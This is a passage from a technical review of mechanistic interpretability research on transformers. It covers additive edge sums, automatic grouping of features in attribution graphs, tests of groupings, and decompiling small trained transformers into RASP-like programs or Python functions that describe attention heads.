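| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Word frequency | Accuracy on other frequency bands | Different edges need not mean different performance |
| Mahale | Analysts' settings | Agreement on individual prompts | Reported circuits and claims depend on the settings |

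The circuit found also depends on the size of the units. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components are largely the same from one example to the next, while circuits made of individual MLP neurons are not. Two analysts could therefore agree about the important heads and MLPs but disagree about the neurons or edges.

Some differences between circuits probably do reflect different mechanisms. The clearest candidates come from Rai and colleagues, who found a few pairs of task variants where neither variant's circuit worked on the other variant's prompts.

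It is harder to establish whether the intact model uses several routes at once. Bayat Makou and colleagues regard their results as direct evidence that searches are unstable and that multiple circuits pass the same test, but as only consistent with parallel routes. A direct test would remove two faithful circuits separately and then together. If the routes are independent, the model should still perform the task after either removal but fail after both. Chen and colleagues' two IOI circuits don't fit this pattern, because removing either one makes the model fail.

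## Replacing many edges with sums and groups

A circuit can be too large to read even if every edge in it is necessary. Two methods shorten its description without deleting anything: adding up the edges that lead into the same input, and treating components that do the same job as one unit.

### Adding up contributions

Each component receives the residual stream as a single vector, the sum of the embedding and all earlier outputs. Suppose a component responds to one direction $d$ in that vector. Its input along $d$ is

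$$\frac{1}{s}\, d^\top \sum_u z_u = \sum_u \frac{d^\top z_u}{s},$$

where $z_u$ is the output of component $u$ and $s$ is the scale from layer normalisation. (Layer normalisation also subtracts the vector's mean, but that step is linear and doesn't affect the argument.) As long as $s$ stays fixed, the contributions add exactly.

If three heads contribute +1.2, +0.8 and −0.5, the receiver's input along $d$ is +1.5. For this prompt, one edge carrying +1.5 could replace the three with the same effect on this receiver.

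The sum doesn't show the effect of removing a single head. Removing the first leaves +0.3, while removing the third raises the total to +2.0, because the third head offsets part of what the other two contribute. Adding scores over positions can hide cancellation in the same way. The sum also doesn't show changes in the scale $s$. If removing the second head shrinks $s$ by 10%, the remaining +0.7 becomes about +0.78.

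The sum is exact for the receiver's input but not necessarily for its output. Suppose the output is $\max(0, r - 0.5)$, where $r$ is the input along $d$. With all three heads, the output is 1.0. Removing each head alone lowers it by 1.0, 0.8 and −0.5, which total 1.3 rather than 1.0. The effects add up only if the receiver's response is also linear, as in an ADDER gate.

Each sum is also specific to one receiver. The 12 edges from the S-Inhibition Heads to the three Name Mover Heads reduce to three sums, one for each Name Mover, because each Name Mover may respond to a different direction. Merging the three sums into one link requires evidence that the Name Movers respond to the same signal.

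### Factual recall as a sum

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, argued that language models recall facts by adding up several partial answers. They mainly studied Pythia-2.8B, on 106 prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". With the normalisation scale fixed, the step from the residual stream to the logits is linear, so they could calculate how much each component adds directly to the logit of any answer. A head's output is a weighted sum over positions, so they could also split each head's contribution by the tokens it attends to.

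They found four mechanisms. The shares in the table leave out several components that lower the correct answer's logit.

| Mechanism | What it does at the final token | Share of the correct answer's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | Attend to "Colosseum" and promote related words such as "Italy" and "Rome" | 18% |
| Relation heads | Attend to "country" and promote many countries | 24% |
| Mixed heads | Attend to both and promote both kinds of word | 27% |
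| MLPs | Promote many countries | 30% |

Most of the mechanisms cannot do the task alone. Subject heads promote facts about the subject even when those facts don't answer the question, so one of them promotes "basketball" even after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads and MLPs promote "Spain" as well as "Italy". But all four mechanisms promote "Italy", so it gets the highest total.

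The same thing can happen within one head. After "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a mixed head in layer 22 adds 1.08 to the logit of "games" and 1.03 to that of "basketball" through its attention to the relation. Its attention to the subject adds another 0.40 to "basketball" but less to "games", so its total contribution is larger for "basketball" (1.43) than for "games" (1.35).

To test whether each mechanism matters, Chughtai and colleagues cut only its direct path to the output, because removing whole components can trigger self-repair. The loss rose in every case, but by very different amounts. On country prompts, it rose by 250% when they cut the direct paths of the subject heads, 710% for the relation heads, 375% for the mixed heads and 207% for the MLPs. On prompts about the main nutrient in a food, cutting the relation heads' direct paths raised it by only 11%.

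Exchanging the outputs of the top five relation heads between prompts with different subjects did no harm on average for sports prompts, which supports the idea that these heads ignore the subject. For country prompts, it slightly reduced the preference for the correct answer.

The separation is less clean in the larger Pythia-6.9B. One head favours the right sport for each athlete while attending only to the relation. This preference disappeared when the researchers blocked attention from the relation tokens to the subject tokens, so an earlier head had probably copied information about the athlete to the relation tokens. The boundaries between head types are also somewhat arbitrary. A head counts as a subject head if the subject tokens contribute more than ten times as much as the relation tokens.

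The additive account justifies summing the contributions to "Italy", but the mechanisms aren't interchangeable. If the prompt is about the Eiffel Tower instead, the subject heads promote "France" while the relation heads behave much as before. A single edge labelled "promotes Italy" would describe the first prompt correctly but wouldn't help explain the second.

### Grouping by role

A group is more useful than a sum for predicting behavior on new prompts if its members respond in the same way. The seven classes in the manual IOI circuit are the standard example. The heads in each class attend to similar things and have similar effects, so a diagram can show seven boxes instead of hundreds of edges.

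Heads in the same class can still behave differently, as the Backup Name Mover Heads do. Grouping heads by attention alone would also work poorly, because it would put the Negative Name Mover Heads with the Name Mover Heads whose effect they oppose.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied the same idea to much smaller units. To build their attribution graphs, they replaced a model's MLPs with transcoders, wider networks that approximate an MLP's output with only a few units active at a time. Each unit, called a feature, is meant to respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of Texas. The graph shows how the features active on one prompt affect each other and the output. A researcher then groups similar features into "supernodes".

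A typical prompt is "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) uses a Gemma 2 graph with 1,182 features for this prompt. An existing human annotation of the prompt groups 21 selected features into five supernodes. Graphs like this suggest that models first go from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin.

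A feature can belong to a supernode even if it has several unrelated meanings, as long as one of them is relevant to the prompt. The grouping therefore applies to one prompt or a family of prompts, and its members may have little in common on other prompts.

### Automatic grouping

Annotating one attribution graph by hand can take one to two hours. Three recent methods automate the work, each using different evidence to decide which features belong together.

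Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group MLP neurons by their causes and effects. For each neuron, they estimate how much each input token contributes to its activation and how much the neuron contributes to each likely output. On one prompt, let $a$ be the cosine similarity between two neurons' input profiles and $b$ the similarity between their output profiles, with negative values set to zero. The score for the pair is

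$$S = \frac{2ab}{a+b},$$

averaged over the prompts on which both neurons appear. With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$, the score is 0.18, while an ordinary average would be 0.5. Two neurons that respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions score zero. A clustering algorithm then divides the neurons into a number of groups that the researcher chooses.

Keeping neurons with opposing effects in separate groups prevents a group's sum from hiding effects that cancel out. With 64 groups, 0.0% of pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects, compared with 10.3% for a standard clustering method. However, the groups were not sharply separated. Their silhouette score was only 0.19, on a scale from −1 to 1 where higher scores mean more compact, distinct groups.

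Arora and colleagues tested each group by setting all its neurons to zero at once. On the Dallas prompt, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Without a group labelled as promoting capital cities, the top answer became "Texas", at 93.4%. Without a group for Dallas and Texas, "Austin" fell to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Most of the other groups had little effect when removed one at a time.

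*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses a simpler method. A language model describes each feature from example texts that activate it, sorts the descriptions into named groups, and finally merges or drops groups. This costs about five cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features.

They compared the results with 15 human-annotated graphs for Gemma-2-2B. Given a group's description, a language model had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group. It succeeded 66.6% of the time for human groups, 80.8% for automatic groups made from the 50 most influential features, and 22.1% for random groups. This test favours the automatic method, which formed its groups from the same kind of descriptions. A person might have grouped features by their place in the graph, which the test doesn't measure. When the language model had to recognise texts that activate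 the group, human and automatic groups scored almost the same (81.8% and 81.7%).

Patel and colleagues' method found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of 100 questions about the capital of the state or country containing a given place. Suppressing that group generally lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling its activity raised it. But on arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture structure that earlier studies had found. Patel and colleagues note that their method ignores each feature's layer, position, and connections to other features.

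Birardi and Paulo instead group features by how they respond when the prompt changes. They run the model on four or five related sentences, record where each feature is most active, and use fixed rules to assign it to a group. A feature that always peaks on "Texas" goes in the "Texas" group, and one that peaks on whatever word comes just before "Austin" goes in the "Say (Austin)" group.

They tested the groups by trying to change the model's answer. To change it from Indianapolis to Saint Paul, they suppressed the groups for Indiana and amplified those for Minnesota. One control used the same number of random features in each layer. Another used the features with the most influence in the graph, matched for total influence. The table shows how often the model gave the new answer.

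| Question | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The groups clearly contain something the controls lack. But the success rates are best cases, because the researchers tried several combinations of groups and several strengths for each pair, and counted the pair as a success if any attempt worked. They gave the random control the same advantage. Also, amplifying a group far beyond its normal level shows what it can do, which may differ from what it does in an ordinary run.

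On 49 swaps that all had Austin as the new answer, automatic groups succeeded 40 times and human groups 38 times. Only the Dallas graph had human annotations, so both methods used automatic groups for the original state. The comparison therefore tests only the part of each swap that promotes the new answer.

### Grouping by position in the prompt

Edges can also be grouped by the positions they connect. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) did this in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* to study in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in the prompt. Their prompts list pairs such as France and Paris, then end with a new country and a separator. In their graph of Gemma-2 2B, one edge between two positions represents all the attention heads, across all layers, that carry information from the first position to the second.

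They ablated such an edge by giving the second position keys and values from a prompt of random words, in place of those it normally receives from the first. Other positions still received the originals.

They began with a simple circuit based on earlier work. Each example's input feeds its own output, as from "France" to "Paris", and all the outputs feed the final separator, where the model produces its answer. The new country feeds the separator too. This circuit processes the examples in parallel. The researchers then added edges that let later examples receive information from earlier ones, and chose the best circuit for each task. These are the accuracies with ten examples:

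| Task | Full model | Parallel circuit | Chosen circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present to past tense | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Country to capital | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Copying | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Capitalisation | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| Person to sport | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

For capitals and capitalisation, processing the examples separately is clearly not enough. With only 100 test prompts per task, the small differences in the other rows mean little. The model first builds a representation of each example, partly from the examples before it, mostly in the lower half of the network. It then combines these representations at the separator, mostly in the middle and upper layers. The same circuits recovered at least 90% of the full accuracy in the 9B and 27B versions of Gemma 2, although the researchers had chosen them on the 2B model.

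Bakalova and colleagues then tested what the groups of edges carry. When they replaced the signals from the example outputs to the separator with signals from other valid examples of the same task, accuracy fell little. When they used mismatched pairs instead, such as France and London, the model failed at four of the five tasks. The model therefore needs these edges to carry the relation between input and output, but not the particular words. In the fifth task, matching people to sports, pairing any person with any sport worked nearly as well.

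Replacing only the keys or only the queries on these edges with those from other valid prompts barely changed accuracy. The separator therefore doesn't depend on finding the examples most similar to the new question. The useful information comes through the values, which makes this step close to a plain average.

Ambiguous examples made the first step more important. Some English verbs, such as "put", have the same present and past forms, so they fit both the past-tense task and copying. With seven such verbs among ten examples, the full model was right 95% of the time, but the parallel circuit's accuracy fell to 56%. Adding edges between neighbouring examples raised this to 68%, and a larger set of edges, including those through the separators, raised it to 89.9%.

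In this larger circuit, the researchers replaced the signals from the three unambiguous examples with signals from a prompt in which every example was unambiguous. Accuracy fell from 90% to 46%, even though the new signals came from the correct task. Making the same replacement for the seven ambiguous examples did not lower accuracy. The signals from the unambiguous examples therefore seem to change when ambiguous examples are present, in a way that helps them prevail. A description that groups all ten examples together as identical would leave out this effect.

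### Merging positions

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) merge positions but keep features separate. They study FLUX.1, which generates an image from a text prompt by removing noise in steps. The image has 1,024 positions and the text 512, so one feature can appear in the graph many times.

Their method relies on exact sums. It replaces the MLPs with transcoders, adds back the transcoders' errors, and fixes the attention weights and normalisation scales at their values for the current input. The value $h$ that determines whether a chosen feature is active then satisfies

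$$h - b = \sum_{\text{sources}} A_{\text{source}},$$

where $b$ is a constant and each $A$ is the contribution of an earlier feature, a transcoder error or part of the input, at one position. They work with $h$ rather than the feature's activation because the activation is zero whenever $h$ is negative, which would break the sum. After the search, they add up each feature's contributions over all positions.

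Merging positions reduces the average graph from 10,640 nodes to 888 for image features, a factor of 12, and from 5,744 to 1,007 for text features, a factor of about 6. The medians fall by factors of 12 and 4. Most of the saving comes from merging error and input nodes. The search examines at most 1,000 features in full and includes the rest in error nodes, so at least nine tenths of the nodes in a typical image graph are errors or inputs before merging. After merging, the median image graph has 900 nodes, and roughly 840 or more of them must be features. Merging positions therefore hardly shortens the list of features a person has to interpret. A separate pruning step reduces the median image graph to 310 nodes.

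Mazur and colleagues merge positions only after searching, so that the search doesn't miss features whose contributions cancel between positions. The merged graph can still hide these features, and it doesn't show where each feature is active, so the researchers keep a map of this. For "A red house on the left and a blue car on the right", the maps show that the features for "left" are active on the phrase about the red house.

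An exact sum can also leave much of the computation unexplained. In the pruned graphs for image features, earlier features account for an average of 46% of $h - b$, and error nodes account for 30%. For text features, the figures are 84% and 3.5%.

### Tests of a grouping

A convincing label is weak evidence for a group, so researchers need to intervene on the whole group. The most common test is joint ablation, which removes every member at once. It can reveal the importance of members that seem unimportant when removed alone because others compensate for them. The effect should match the group's label and differ from the effect of removing a similar set of other components. This comparison is needed because many interventions can damage a model's output. In three of the four domains that Birardi and Paulo studied, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups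 did.

A group can have a strong effect that doesn't fit its label. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt that led Llama to give harmful medical advice in 28% of its answers. Removing a group labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, as the label would suggest. But removing another group, labelled "medication safety deflection", lowered it to 0%, the opposite of what its label would suggest.

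Joint ablation also cannot determine exactly which components belong in a group. Mazur and colleagues suppressed a feature for the colour red together with three others, to make FLUX.1 draw objects in unusual colours, such as a white stop sign. When they chose the three from an attribution graph, the requested colour appeared in 82.1% of images. When they chose features that tend to be active at the same time as the red one, it appeared in 76.7%, which was not a significant difference. Suppressing the features chosen from the graph destroyed the object in 13.8% of images, compared with 21.7% for the features chosen by co-activity.

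Exchanging members is a stricter test of whether they have the same role. In the example with three heads, a researcher could silence the head that contributes +0.8 and strengthen the first head from +1.2 to +2.0. The total stays at +1.5, so this receiver's input doesn't change. If the two heads are interchangeable, the swap should also preserve the model's behaviour on other prompts and at other receivers. A subject head and a relation head would probably fail this test, because strengthening the relation head could make up for the lost support for "Italy" but would also promote "Spain".

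A related test swaps signals between prompts, as Bakalova and colleagues did with valid and mismatched examples. If a group carries only information about the task, signals from another prompt should work equally well only if that prompt has the same task.

A third test replaces the whole group with one combined vector. Using the exact sum of the members' outputs on the same prompt proves nothing, because later components already receive only the sum. (If the members are in different layers, a component between them receives only part of it.) A more informative test uses one fixed direction $w$ for all prompts and a single number $c(x)$ for each prompt $x$:

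$$\sum_{u \in G} z_u(x) \approx c(x)\, w.$$

If the model behaves the same when the right-hand side replaces the group $G$, one signal is enough to describe what the group sends. Otherwise, the members carry several signals, and a single edge would omit some of that information.

The closest existing case is the function vector, which comes from earlier work on in-context learning that Bakalova and colleagues build on. Researchers combine the outputs of several attention heads at the end of a prompt into one vector that represents the task. Inserting this vector into a prompt without examples can be enough to make the model perform the task. To show that the vector can replace the heads, researchers would also have to remove the heads' separate outputs from an ordinary run, insert the vector, and check that the model's answers stay the same.

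## Describing attention heads as short programs

Sums and groups shorten the description of what edges do on particular prompts, but a program can express a rule that holds for prompts of any length, such as "find the earlier copy of this token and read what came after it". To get such rules out of trained transformers, researchers have either translated a whole small model into code and then deleted most of the code, or asked a language model to write a short Python function that imitates a single attention head.

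### Select and aggregate

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), a programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Its variables are sequences with one value for each token position. Element-wise operations change each value separately, as an MLP does. Information moves between positions only through a pair of operations that together correspond to an attention head. "Select" applies a yes-or-no rule to every pair of positions, such as "the two tokens are equal", to decide which positions each position reads. "Aggregate" averages the values at the selected positions. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn* (2023) writes the pair as a matrix operation:

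$$\mathrm{out}_i = \sum_j S_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad S_{ij} = \frac{M_{ij}}{\sum_k M_{ik}}.$$

Here $M_{ij}$ is 1 if position $i$ selects position $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $v_j$ is the value at position $j$.

Suppose the text is "a b a a" and the last position selects all four positions. If (1, 0) stands for "a" and (0, 1) for "b", the average is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left[(1,0) + (0,1) + (1,0) + (1,0)\right] = \left(\tfrac{3}{4}, \tfrac{1}{4}\right).$$

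A single line that selects every token and averages them is enough to find the majority, because the more frequent token has the larger number in the average. For a text of 100 tokens, the average has 100 terms, but the line stays the same. A graph with a separate node for each position would need 100 edges for this step.

An average gives shares rather than counts, but a program can recover the counts if the text begins with a marker that appears only once. In a text consisting of the marker followed by "a a b", the shares are 1/4 for the marker, 2/4 for "a" and 1/4 for "b". Dividing the letters' shares by the marker's share gives counts of 2 for "a" and 1 for "b".

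*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. A selector becomes a head's query and key matrices, aggregation becomes its value and output matrices, and an element-wise operation becomes an MLP. Researchers know what a compiled model computes, so they can use it to check a circuit discovery method. Miller and colleagues examined an apparently inert edge in a miniature transformer that does the same calculation as one of Tracr's example programs.

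Recovering a program from weights is harder. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024) trained a transformer to do this, using about 533,000 pairs of RASP programs and compiled weights. On new compiled models, 73% of the programs it produced behaved the same as the originals. But compiled weights are sparse and orderly, while training produces dense weights, so this result is weak evidence that the method would work on trained models. *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023) and *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) instead modified the transformer so that it is easy to convert into a program after training.

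### Translating a trained transformer exactly

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for translating ordinarily trained transformers with the standard GPT-2 design into a dialect of RASP called D-RASP (Decompiled RASP). Selection in D-RASP uses graded scores, as real attention does, instead of yes-or-no rules.

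Every program starts with two variables. At position $i$, $\mathrm{token}(i)$ is a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks the token there, and $\mathrm{pos}(i)$ marks the position in the same way. A select line compares a query variable $v_q$ with a key variable $v_k$ through a matrix $A$:

$$\alpha(i,s) = v_q(i)^\top A\, v_k(s).$$

An aggregate line adds up one or more of these selectors, turns the totals into attention weights, and averages a variable $w$ over the positions up to $i$:

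$$v(i) = \sum_{s \le i} a_{is}\, w(s), \qquad a_{is} = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_p \alpha_p(i,s)\right)}{\sum_{s' \le i} \exp\left(\sum_p \alpha_p(i,s')\right)}.$$

With no selectors, every total is 0, so all the weights are equal, as in the "a b a a" example. Finally, project lines multiply variables by matrices to produce logits.

The translation relies on the residual stream being a sum. Before the first block, the stream at position $i$ is $E\,\mathrm{token}(i) + P\,\mathrm{pos}(i)$, where $E$ and $P$ are the token and position embedding matrices. A head's attention score multiplies one such sum by another, so it splits into four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each term becomes a select line. For the token-token term, the matrix is

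$$A = E^\top Q^\top K E,$$

where $Q$ and $K$ are the head's query and key matrices. Its rows and columns stand for tokens, so a person can look up how strongly one token attends to another. The dimensions of the residual stream, which usually mean nothing on their own, have disappeared. Two aggregate lines then average the tokens and the positions, for a total of six lines per head in the first block.

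Layer normalisation would prevent this split, because it divides the stream by a standard deviation that depends on all the terms at once. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a constant can replace the division:

$$\frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x) + \epsilon}}\,\gamma + \beta \;\;\longrightarrow\;\; (x - \bar{x})\,\gamma' + \beta.$$

If the two sides are equal, the D-RASP program computes exactly what the transformer does. In practice the replacement is only approximate. The method learns the constants $\gamma'$ and then checks whether the model still gives the same answers.

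### Why the exact program is so long

The translation gives every path through the model its own variable. With four heads, each existing variable acquires four averaged versions, which multiplies the number of variables by five. If the method also splits each MLP into separate functions of single variables, as it tries to do, the number doubles again. Each head then needs a select line for every pair of variables and an aggregate line for every variable. Huang and colleagues' formula gives these figures for a model with four layers of four heads:

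| Part of the model | Variables available at the start | Lines added |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Layer 2 | 20 | 1,780 |
| Layer 3 | 200 | 161,800 |
| Layer 4 | 2,000 | 16,018,000 |
| Output | 20,000 | 20,002 |

The total is 16,201,616 lines. The same formula gives more than $10^{32}$ lines for GPT-2 small. An exact translation must therefore be shortened before it is useful as an explanation.

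The method prunes the model in three stages with learned edge masks, much as Edge Pruning does. The first stage works on the ordinary graph of components and also learns the constants for layer normalisation. Removing one edge at this stage can eliminate thousands of program lines before they are generated, so the method never writes out the full program. The second stage expands the surviving edges into paths and prunes those, and the third prunes individual select lines. The method replaces each pruned signal with a learned constant. In the first two stages, this constant is the same at every token position because a program line has to apply at every position.

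After pruning, the method tries to replace the learned matrices with primitives, which are simple matrices from a library. The primitive `k==q` selects positions where the key equals the query, and `k==q-1` selects the preceding position. Primitives for MLPs include leaving a variable unchanged and "hardening" it, which sets its largest entry to 1 and the others to 0. If no primitive works, the method tries to make a select or project matrix sparse, with whole-number entries, and a person must interpret what remains.

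Huang and colleagues count a program as faithful if it gives the same answer as the model on at least 90% of inputs. For tasks with several output tokens, all of them must match. Among the programs that pass, the method picks the shortest. The threshold applies to the pruned program, and adding primitives afterwards can lower the match. The match fell from 92% to 80% for a program for three interleaved majority problems and from 94% to 86% for one for counting, although the average match stayed at 95%.

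On the task of finding the most frequent letter in a string, the four-layer model's program shrank from 16 million lines to three, which average all the tokens, use each token's share as its logit, and choose the largest. A one-layer model's program started at 56 lines and ended up essentially the same.

### A program for copying

A two-layer model with one head per layer learned to copy a list of numbers without repeats. Apart from special rules for the markers at the start, middle and end, this is the program that Huang and colleagues recovered:

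```
s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))
a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1 + bias)
```

Suppose the list is 7, 3, 9, and the model has already written the first 7 of its copy.

| Variable | Start | List | List | List | Separator | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
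| Token | start marker | 7 | 3 | 9 | separator | 7 |
| `a1`, the previous token | – | start marker | 7 | 3 | 9 | separator |

The first two lines store the previous token at each position. The third selects the position where that stored token equals the current token, 7. That position holds the 3, which the fourth line retrieves as the next output. When the copy is complete, no number is left to retrieve, and the bias makes the model produce the end marker.

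This is an induction head, a mechanism researchers had already found by hand in language models. Other researchers had predicted that transformers would copy lists this way. The prediction makes the result more convincing, since the method wasn't designed to look for this particular program.

### Which models can be decompiled?

Huang and colleagues expected the method to work mainly on models that generalise to inputs longer than those they were trained on. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn* had suggested that transformers do this on tasks with short RASP programs. The models were trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens. In the table, a model counts as generalising if it was at least 90% accurate on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens. Each formal language is a set of strings defined by simple rules, such as all strings of balanced brackets nested up to a certain depth, and the model has to list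 which symbols could come next.

| Models | Decompiled, if they generalised | Decompiled, if they did not |
|---|---|---|
| 31 models on 11 algorithmic tasks | 13 of 13 | 0 of 18 |
| 17 models on 17 formal languages | 9 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

The perfect split on algorithmic tasks is less impressive than it looks, because ten of the 18 failures are earlier checkpoints from two training runs. Three of the nine formal languages that worked needed no attention; for example, the program for strings of only 1s always gives the same output. In all five failures among models that generalised, a constant could not replace the division in layer normalisation.

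Huang and colleagues also found exceptions when they trained ten models with different random seeds on each of the eight algorithmic tasks where generalisation was possible. Of these 80 models, 56 generalised and 56 could be decompiled, but the two groups were not identical. On one copying task, all ten models generalised but only seven could be decompiled. On the interleaved majority task, two could be decompiled although none generalised. The correlation between generalisation and decompilation is strong, but failing to decompile a model doesn't prove that it lacks a simple algorithm, and succeeding doesn't prove that it will generalise.

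Some of the failures may also be due to models behaving erratically on long inputs. The program has to match the model on inputs of up to 150 tokens, so it has to reproduce that behaviour too. Huang and colleagues checked six models that were nearly perfect on short inputs and poor on long ones. When they required a match only up to 50 tokens, three of the six became decompilable. The other three did not, which suggests that their computation is complicated even where it gives the right answers.

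All these models are tiny, with one, two or four layers, at most four heads per layer, and a residual stream of at most 256 dimensions. Each learned a single artificial task. They also use GPT-2's way of representing positions, which most newer language models don't use. Huang and colleagues think a short program is unlikely to describe a whole language model, because its training data are so varied. They consider it plausible that language models contain short programs for particular tasks, and induction heads are some evidence for this. However, Huang and colleagues did not test the method on a language model.

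### Writing Python for attention patterns

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) started with pretrained language models and had the narrower goal of finding a function that takes a sentence and predicts one head's attention weights. They recorded each head's attention on simple children's stories and gave a summary of its largest weights to another language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4. That model wrote a Python function and revised it once after being shown where it did best and worst. Writing functions for all 1,664 heads in four models cost about $150.

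The score is an intersection over union, but for attention weights instead of edges. If $A$ is the real attention matrix and $\hat{A}$ the predicted one,

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A, \hat{A}) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}.$$

Suppose a token gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2 to two positions, and the function predicts 1 and 0. The smaller values at each position add up to 0.8 and the larger ones to 1.2, so the IoU is 0.67 even though the function places 80% of the weight correctly.

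Hayes and colleagues scored the function written for each head and also searched the whole collection for the function that best fitted that head. They report one average for the best-fitting functions in the main text and a different one in an appendix.

| Model | Heads | Function written for the head | Best function, main text | Best function, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
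| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | 704 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 672 | – | 0.79 | – |

In both sets of figures, the best functions capture most of the attention weight on average and fit far better than random or uniform attention. But a substantial fraction of heads scored below 0.6, and the fit was worse for BERT, an older model in which tokens can attend to both earlier and later tokens.

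For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads and 99.9% of TinyLlama's, the best function was written by the language model for a different head. So the scores mostly come from a shared library of common patterns, not from successful explanations of individual heads. Many GPT-2 heads, especially in the early layers, attend mainly to the first token. These heads may behave differently on the few tokens where they attend elsewhere, but IoU can still be high because those differences involve little of the total weight.

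Hayes and colleagues suggest that heads in larger models are easier to describe because each is more specialised. But the functions written for individual heads showed the opposite, fitting TinyLlama much worse than GPT-2. The best scores may also be higher because a model with more heads supplies more functions to choose from. With only three models of this kind, the effect of size remains uncertain.

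### Replacing heads with functions

A function can match an attention pattern and still miss the part that affects the model's output. Hayes and colleagues therefore replaced real attention weights with the functions' predictions while the models ran, starting with the heads that had the highest IoU. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gives lower probabilities to the actual next tokens. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average across the three models in the table. On six multiple-choice tests of science and common sense, replacing up to 30–40% of the heads did not significantly lower accuracy.

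Two controls modified the heads in the same order. The first gave each head a function from the wrong category, which raised perplexity by more than 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads. This shows that the choice of function matters, but the control is easy to beat because a wrong attention pattern feeds misleading information into later layers. The second, a better control, set each head's output to zero and did less damage than the wrong functions.

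In GPT-2 and Llama, replacing heads with their matching functions preserved perplexity better than zeroing them at every level tested. In TinyLlama, there was no visible difference until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or zeroed. The results were weaker on multiple-choice questions, where zeroing heads worked about as well as replacing them until roughly half of GPT-2's heads, or a third of TinyLlama's, were affected. Hayes and colleagues conclude that the first heads they replaced are mostly attention sinks, which put their weight on the first token and contribute little.

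The 30–40% figure therefore overstates how much of a model's computation the functions explain. Heads with easily described patterns often matter little, and these heads were replaced first because replacement began with the highest IoU. Each test also used only 200 questions, so a loss of a few percentage points could go unnoticed. The heads replaced later provide stronger evidence, since the functions did better than deletion there.

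A fairer score would measure how much of the damage from deleting a head each function prevents when it replaces that head. If deleting a head raises perplexity by 20% and replacing it raises perplexity by 5%, the function has prevented three quarters of the damage. A function with a high IoU can still prevent none of it, as when deletion and replacement both raise perplexity by 1%.

Even a function that passes this test describes only where a head attends. The model's value and output matrices still determine what information the head moves and how that information affects later components. A Name Mover Head and a Negative Name Mover Head can both attend to "Mary" and have opposite effects on the answer. The function also doesn't show how heads work together, such as when one head's output affects where another attends. A D-RASP program includes both kinds of information. In the copying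 program, `v=token` specifies what each head moves, and the use of `a1` in the third line shows how the first head influences the second.

### When one line replaces many edges

A program line replaces the most links between positions when the same rule applies at many of them. To copy a list of 50 numbers, the second head in the copying model uses about 50 links, one for each output step. A list of 51 numbers needs a different set of links, but the selector `k==q` covers both lists. Huang and colleagues point out that a circuit would have to connect the prediction to every position, because the relevant number could be anywhere. This is true if the circuit has to cover lists of different lengths, but for a fixed length, each output step always reads from the same position.

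The saving largely disappears if the graph doesn't separate positions. With tokens and positions as separate inputs, the copying circuit has seven edges, three into each head and one from the second head to the output. The program has six lines, so it is barely shorter, but it also shows what the edges do, which the circuit doesn't.

Describing circuits as programs can also remove unnecessary distinctions between them. The ten models that Huang and colleagues trained to find the most frequent letter had seven different pruned graphs but only one program. A program doesn't record which head or layer performs each operation, so two models can share a program even if they use different heads. The same thing happened to some extent in four of the eight tasks. In sorting, however, ten models had the same graph but two different programs. These comparisons are all between separately trained models,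 so they don't show that the different circuits researchers find within one language model would reduce to the same program.

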